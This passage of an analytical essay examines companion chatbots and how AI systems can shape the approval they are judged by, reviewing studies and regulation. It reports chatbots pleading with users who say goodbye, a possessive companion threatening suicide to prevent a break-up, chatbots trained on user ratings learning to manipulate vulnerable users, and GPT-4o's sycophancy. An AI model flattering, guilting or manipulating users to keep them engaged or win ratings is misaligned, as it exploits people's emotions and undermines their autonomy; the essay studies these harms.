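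A second study, in which 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the questionnaires about a month later, helps to interpret that last result. The people who spent a month discussing politics were in better emotional health than this group, and those who spent it discussing their own lives were about the same. People who discussed their own lives may therefore have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups could explain these results. The same doubt applies to their finding that the odds of someone choosing to say a final goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation.

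The experiment used Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that is far smaller than the leading systems. A newer model might appeal to people more strongly or for longer. The participants were paid members of the public, and most had never used AI for companionship. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can increase people's longing for it, so the app may be part of the reason Ruth feels lonely at 23:20.

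### What people in long relationships describe

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people with much longer histories. All had started romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults, and some of these relationships had lasted more than a year. Thirteen of the participants also shared excerpts from their chats in a diary.

Much of the pressure they described came well before any goodbye. The chatbots ended almost every message with another question. One woman told her companion each morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his chatbot asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another woman's AI boyfriend would block her after arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

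Some of the chatbots also resisted break-ups. When one woman tried to leave a character that had become possessive, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat left her scared to try another AI relationship.

People in the same study also described things they valued. One woman felt lonely while travelling and sent her companion a photo of where she was. It recommended a restaurant, which she later found, and said it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew it had made up the trip, but she still stopped feeling lonely. An autistic user said that talking to his companion about his family helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Another woman's companion encouraged her to go out and meet people, and said it would always be there for her.

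These accounts can't show how common any of this is. Sixteen people volunteered, some had already posted publicly about their relationships, and each chose which excerpts to share. But the accounts describe pressures that an audit of farewells would miss.

Chen and Hiniker group such tactics as "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships in a way that serves the product's interests instead of the user's. Their definition depends on whose interests a tactic serves, while the endorsement test depends on what the user thinks of it. The woman who had to pay to make up with her AI boyfriend might say, when calm, that she wanted the drama. The app would then pass the endorsement test, at least in her case, but its tactic could still fit Chen and Hiniker's definition.

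### Comfort and grief

Experiments support the people who say that companions help them. De Freitas reviews experiments, including several he worked on, in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The best explanation was that people felt heard. People who used a companion every day for a week felt this relief each day, but it didn't build up. In a six-week trial, students who received a companion designed for wellness reported better well-being than students who didn't. In a separate study, 3% of Replika users said that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. A judge shouldn't dismiss these self-reports, although they aren't trial results.

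In one trial, though, people texted every day with either a companion chatbot or a randomly assigned human peer, and the peer reduced loneliness more. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Chen and Hiniker cite another randomised trial, co-authored by Loewenstein, in which having an AI companion drew some groups' time and energy away from other people.

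These findings conflict less than they seem to. Relief that fades within hours wouldn't necessarily show up in a questionnaire at the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues also mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so their result doesn't show that a companion is no better than nothing. A companion's value depends on what it replaces, and at 23:20 Ruth's was replacing sleep rather than an evening with a friend.

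People can also grieve when a company changes or withdraws a model. After Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' posts on Reddit became sadder, and many wrote as if they had lost someone. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5 produced a similar but weaker reaction. In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than anything else they were asked about except a pet. They didn't expect to be much more disappointed than they would be by losing a favourite app or car, which suggests that mourning is the right word.

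Grief shows that people were attached, but it doesn't show whether the attachment was good for them, since people also grieve for bad partners. Grief is also a hot state, so someone who begs a company to restore her companion the day after losing it is judging while she longs for it intensely. But her pain is a harm whether or not the relationship was good for her, and a company that encouraged the attachment bears some responsibility for that pain, even if she approved of everything until the day of the change.

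### Judging the plea separately from the evening

Ruth's verdicts conflict about whether it was good to stay, but they may agree about the plea. A guest who stays at a party because the host lied about the time of the last train can be glad to have stayed and still object to the lie. So a judge should ask Ruth about both the staying and the plea. Her answers might look like this.

| Question | Ruth at 23:30 | Ruth on a calm afternoon |
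|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you stayed? | Yes | No |
| Had you decided to leave when you typed goodnight? | Yes | Yes |
| Would a friendly goodbye have been all right? | Yes | Yes |
| Knowing that apps plead with many users who say goodbye, are you content that this one pleaded with you? | No | No |

If she gives these answers, the plea exploited her, even though she is glad at 23:30 that she stayed. It used her reluctance to walk out on something that sounded hurt, and she doesn't endorse that in either state, so the judge doesn't have to decide which state has more authority. The judge also doesn't have to rank staying against leaving, because the short, warm goodbye from the scored example would have satisfied all her verdicts.

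The last question matters most. Accepting that a friendly goodbye would have been fine is weaker than objecting to the plea, because someone can be happy with either. If Ruth says at 23:30 that the plea touched her, and on a calm afternoon that it was a cheap trick, her verdicts on the plea also conflict. The judge then has to look at her reasons for each.

One likely reason is that Ruth falsely believed the chatbot was really hurt, which would let the judge discard her approval at 23:30. Reminding her that she is talking to software may not correct that belief. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study said he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but he still felt she existed. It is better to ask Ruth what she thought would happen to the chatbot if she left.

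When Ruth said goodbye at 23:20, she was already deep in the conversation and probably already lonely, but she still decided to go to bed. That in-the-moment verdict agreed with her plan from 23:00. Her hot and calm verdicts began to disagree only after the app replied. People are free to change their minds, and a friend who answers a goodnight with real news gives them a good reason to. But the app's plea gave Ruth no information that she would want to act on if she understood it.

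### When the user calmly approves

Martin, a hypothetical 67-year-old widower, talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening. He knows that it is software, he has read about how such apps respond when users say goodbye, and he sees his daughter on Sundays. He approves of the arrangement while he is talking, the next morning and months later. By the endorsement test, the relationship doesn't exploit him. His daughter may find it sad, but only his own verdicts count under this test.

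Checking that Martin isn't merely resigned is harder than it would be with a feed. An auditor could ask a feed user to go a week without autoplay and then choose again. But if Martin goes a week without his companion, he may miss it badly, and an answer given on the third day would come from a hot state that the test had produced. It is better to ask him on an ordinary morning while he still has access, and again after a break that he chose and that lasted long enough for the longing to fade. The auditor should also ask whether he still enjoys the conversations as much as before. If he enjoys them less but misses them more, he should consider that when deciding whether to approve, but it doesn't overrule his approval.

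Martin can approve of the relationship without approving of every part of it. He might value the evening conversation but dislike being asked whether he still cares, or he might enjoy the pleas. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Most people resisted the manipulation when they recognised it as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. If Martin knows that the pleas keep people on the app and still likes being missed, the pleas don't exploit him.

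The app can therefore exploit Ruth but not Martin with the same words, and it can't tell the two apart by how they say goodbye. It could give everyone a plain goodbye by default and let Martin choose a clingier character in the settings between conversations.

### Rules on breaks and exits

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots. Under the enacted text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, an operator that knows a user is a minor must by default issue a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The reminder must tell the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the operator must also tell users of any age that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

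An earlier version of the bill included a duty to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The enacted law doesn't contain that duty. The main duties that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes are disclosure, procedures for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and safeguards for minors.

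China's rules cover more of what happened to Ruth. Five government agencies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Article 8 bars providers from catering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or their real relationships suffer. It also bars emotional manipulation that pushes users towards decisions against their own interests. The service must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and providers can't offer minors virtual partners. Article 19 requires a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. A draft also told providers not to obstruct users who want to end a session, according to the law firm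 Mayer Brown (2026).

| Rule | Whom it protects | Verdict it favours |
|---|---|---|
| California's three-hour break reminder | Known minors | The calm one, weakly: it prompts a second thought but leaves the choice to the person in the conversation |
| China's two-hour break reminder | Everyone | The calm one, weakly, for the same reason |
| California's duty to disclose that the chatbot is artificial | Anyone who might be misled | Neither: it corrects a mistake that could distort both |
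| China's convenient exit | Everyone | The in-the-moment one, if the person wants to leave |
| China's ban on manipulation against users' interests | Everyone | Neither, until someone decides what those interests are |
| China's ban on virtual partners for minors | Minors | Neither: it overrides both |

Neither break reminder would have reached Ruth. She is an adult, so California's doesn't apply to her, and she talked from 23:00 to 00:50, ten minutes short of China's two-hour threshold. A reminder based on session length can also miss longing that builds over many short sessions. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people's daily conversations added up to little more than three hours over the month, and no session came close to triggering a reminder.

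The exit rule fits Ruth's case better, but it may require very little. She could have closed the app at any time. If a convenient exit means only a working button, an app can provide one and still plead with every user who tries to leave. The draft's ban on obstruction would cover those pleas only if regulators counted emotional pressure as obstruction.

Article 8 addresses emotional pressure directly, but an official applying it to Ruth would have to decide whether staying was against her interests, and her own verdicts conflict on that question.

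A rule about replies to goodbyes would avoid that question. When a user says she is leaving, the chatbot would say goodbye briefly, without a plea or a hint that it has more to tell. The rule would need an exception for messages that suggest self-harm, because goodbye can then mean something else. It respects the decision the user has just announced, whatever state she is in, and she can still stay. Flourish's record suggests that companies can comply, and regulators could check by sending each app a few hundred farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did. But more than three-quarters of the conversations in each of the researchers' three datasets contained no farewell. A chatbot that ends every message with a question could follow the rule and still keep its users up late, because they never say goodbye.

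## When the system shapes the verdict it is judged by

Martin approves of his companion chatbot in every state, so it passes the endorsement test. But by the time anyone asks him, he may have spent hundreds of hours with the app. If those hours produced his approval, his approval is weaker evidence than it seems.

There are three ways a system can pass an endorsement test without deserving to. It can collect the verdict at a favourable moment, like a hotel that asks for a review over the welcome drink. It can create the state in which people approve, as Ruth's app may do if weeks of warm conversation make her long for it. Or it can change what people approve of when they are calm, as Alice's assistant did by soothing her worries about health. Asking again on a calm afternoon helps in the first two cases but not in Alice's, because the assistant changed the standards she applies when calm.

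This can happen without anyone intending it. Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more common. If flattery or false reassurance raises the ratings, training makes it more common too, even if no one at the company knows why the ratings went up.

### What training on approval produces

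Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of rating at a favourable moment. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given at the end of each conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A language model stood in for the customers during training. Then 200 people each received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and questioned one of the chatbots about products whose features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy and rated the service out of five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again.

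| What the chatbot's training used | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings at the end of the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A company that collected only the early ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. The later ratings showed which one was worse because its false promises had a visible result. They wouldn't reveal the problem with an assistant like Alice's, since a customer whose wants have changed to fit the product wouldn't be disappointed.

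In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. After training, the chatbot left out the drawbacks and far more users went ahead. It had raised its ratings by putting users in a state in which they rated it more highly. The researchers concede that this setting is unrealistic.

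They also simulated people who told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained chatbot encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found it no worse than before. An auditor who sampled 100 users would have about a 13% chance of missing the vulnerable 2% entirely (0.98¹⁰⁰). However, the simulated users' backgrounds contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and real users may be harder to tell apart.

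A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a later post, it disclosed that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company suspected that several changes, including this one, had combined to cause the problem, and that together they had weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

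OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help if people rate too early. But it could also reward a system for changing what satisfies them.

### What users approved of in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Her approval isn't part of the definition, so she can be disempowered and still be content.

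Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers had a language model rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user, from none to severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. It applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user in some way.

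The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

The researchers also found signs that some users had been affected. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, people came to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted accounts of reality. They appeared to act on these beliefs, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

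The endorsement test would catch the regretted messages but miss most of the false beliefs, which may have done more damage. A judge can discard approval that rests on a false belief only after learning that the belief is false, and these users wouldn't have reported it. In the rated conversations, approval was above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. It was much lower when there were signs of a distorted action, partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs.

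A study of single transcripts can't establish that Claude caused these beliefs. Many users arrived with a suspicion and asked for confirmation, which they might have found elsewhere. The study also can't show whether anyone's calm standards changed, because it has no record of what users thought later. By the next week, a believer may have dropped the belief, or a satisfied user may have regretted a message.

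The higher approval ratings also show only a correlation. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The language model's severity ratings were rough too. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

The researchers tested more directly whether training would favour disempowering replies. Developers often train with a preference model, software that predicts which replies people will prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model pick the best from larger and larger selections. The share of disempowering replies among its picks neither rose nor fell substantially. So although users'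 raw ratings favoured disempowering conversations, this preference model didn't clearly push towards or away from them.

### Initial, current and final preferences

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues published what appears to be the first general mathematical statement of the underlying problem for AI alignment. A 2022 paper by Carroll and others had already formalised it for recommender systems, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026).

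In a standard model, a system takes an action a in a state of the world s, which leads to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so it depends on the state the person is in when she judges. Each action can also change θ:

(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}) ~ T(· | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

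The system's current action affects, with some randomness, the next state of both the world and the person. The designer then has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes such material and scores it at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores it at +100. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0 and the system acts three times.

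| Preferences that do the scoring | Score for showing conspiracies three times | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob starts with | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Those he has at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Converts him |
| Those he ends with | 100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Converts him |

Judging by initial preferences gives the right answer here only because Bob starts out sceptical. If he already believed in conspiracy theories, the same rule would keep him believing, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. The rule can also make people miserable. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he hates it.

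Scoring each step by the person's current preferences can reward a system for changing the person, even though it seems fairer. Suppose Ruth gives her app a score of 5 each evening, and would give it 6 if she were lonelier. Making her lonelier would at first lower its scores by a total of 20. The higher scores would make up for this loss after 20 evenings, so a system that maximises its total score over a week would not make her lonelier, but one that maximises it over a year would. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after changing. In these cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the changed person gives a higher average reward.

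Planning over a shorter period isn't a complete solution. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses trust later, so a short-sighted system chooses it even when a system that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues consider recommender systems trained on engagement the closest real example of scoring by current preferences.

Judging a system by the person's final preferences fails most plainly, because the system can earn a perfect score by changing the person until they approve. Ordinary training on human ratings has a similar problem, since people rate a reply after it has affected them. Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement condition has the same weakness if used alone, because it judges events from the person's final state. They combine it with other conditions, including a limit on the total conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. But Alice's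 assistant might satisfy that too, since she feels less conflict about junk food once she has stopped worrying about her health. Stopping the assistant would require a limit on how far it may shift her preferences or beliefs, which Kanwal and Tran also want.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all and find a flaw in each. Their most cautious proposal allows a system to act only if every version of the person that could come about would find the result at least as good as having no system. Like the unanimity rule for Ruth's verdicts, it often permits no action. In Bob's case, it rules out everything except doing nothing. The rule also gives a veto to people who don't exist yet. If Bob could become a conspiracy theorist, that possible Bob's objection might block an article that would have kept him from becoming one.

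These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice. They also assume that the designer knows the person's preferences and how they change, which makes the problem look easier than it is.

Later work has mostly extended the problem without solving it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence people so that the preferences they state fit the model used in training. It shows that even collecting people's verdicts can shape those verdicts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" for a system that gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own ends while appearing to serve them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* considers populations whose values change, rather than one person.

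### Whose verdict can serve as a baseline

To find out whether a system has shaped a verdict, a judge must compare the verdict with something else. Four comparisons are available, and they detect different things.

| Baseline | A favourable moment | An induced state | Changed standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's verdict before exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mixed with other changes in her life |
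| People randomly kept unexposed | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only for a group |
| The person's verdict after time away | Yes | Usually | Only if they wear off |
| Her verdict after learning the method | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if her old standards survive |

A verdict from before exposure is easy to collect, but only if somebody asks in time. Ruth's 23:00 plan doesn't qualify if she has been using the app for months. The main weakness of such a verdict is that someone who has never used a companion chatbot may dismiss it out of ignorance. Rebecca Dresser distrusted a healthy woman's instructions about dementia because the woman was likewise judging a life she hadn't tried. Treating an early verdict as final would also repeat the mistake of locking in Bob's initial preferences.

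Randomly withholding the system from some people separates its effect from everything else that changes. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two groups approve of losing sleep to talk to a chatbot. Six months later, 50% of those who received the app approve, compared with 42% of those who didn't. Comparing the first group before and after would suggest that the app raised approval by 20 percentage points, but comparing the two groups suggests that it raised approval by only 8. Such a trial has to be large, and it withholds a possibly useful product from people for months. It also can't identify which users changed their minds because of the app, or establish that the change was bad.

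A trial like this is hard to run once nearly everyone uses a product. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which a random group of people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election. They followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher well-being. But they had already used Facebook, so the study shows the effects of quitting, not what they would have been like if they had never joined. They also still lived among people who used it.

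Time away from the system deprives the user of whatever comfort or convenience it gave her. If her approval fades once the longing has passed, it probably depended on the state the system had created. If her approval lasts, the judge learns less, because the user may have been right all along or the system may have changed her permanently, as long drug use can. People who agree to a long break are also likely to be those who can most easily do without the system.

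A company can quickly tell people how its system influenced them if it knows, but it may not, because training can produce a tactic that nobody designed. Liang and colleagues told buyers how their purchase had turned out, which is easier than explaining what had steered them towards it. People might also judge the same message differently depending on whether they are told "the app encourages longer conversations" or "the app plays on your guilt". And disclosure can't restore standards a person has lost, so Alice might hear exactly how her assistant soothed her and thank it again.

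A researcher could combine the baselines by randomly assigning people to use the app or not, giving both groups the same neutral account of how it keeps people talking, and asking both whether they would accept being influenced that way. If 70% of users accept it and only 30% of the others do, using the app probably changed how people judge the method. That still wouldn't show which group is right. The researcher would have to ask the users what they have learned that the others don't know, and check whether it is true.

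### Friends, books and education

Someone could object that this suspicion would also apply to friends, books and schools. Like the music teacher in the discussion of addiction, they change the people who later judge them, and few people hold that against them. Kanwal and Tran similarly call influence on preferences natural and expected, and note that philosophers since Aristotle have wanted moral education to shape what people desire.

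Bob's numbers support the objection. Suppose a friend keeps lending him long Russian novels. He hates the first one (−100), but reading it turns him into someone who loves them (+100). The scores are the same as for the conspiracy theories, yet most people would think his friend had done him a favour. Anyone who condemned every influence that changes the person judging it would have to condemn the friend too.

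So a change in standards isn't wrong in itself, and the approval that follows still counts. How much it counts depends partly on whether anything besides approval keeps the influence in check, which the scores don't show. A mathematics teacher may want her pupils to like her, but they also have to solve the exam problems. A chatbot trained mainly on ratings has no comparable check, and training can try far more variations on far more people than any friend could. The difference is one of degree, since publishers print what sells and some teachers depend on their students' ratings.

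It also matters whether the influence would still work if it were explained. Bob's friend can say "I'm lending you these because I think you'll come to love them" without spoiling the effect. A plea that works because a chatbot sounds hurt would probably lose much of its force if the user were told why the chatbot had sent it. Finally, the person should still be able to hear from others and change her mind. Bob can read hostile reviews of the novels, whereas a conspiracy theory may lead him to treat every critic as part of the plot.

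None of these conditions is necessary. Parents shape small children who couldn't understand an explanation, and a novel may move readers because they don't notice how it does so. But the conditions give a judge something to check when everyone involved says they are happy. Martin knows how companion apps respond to goodbyes, and he still sees his daughter on Sundays. If the app had gradually persuaded him that only it understood him, and he had stopped seeing her, he might say just as calmly that he was content, but a judge would have much less reason to believe him.
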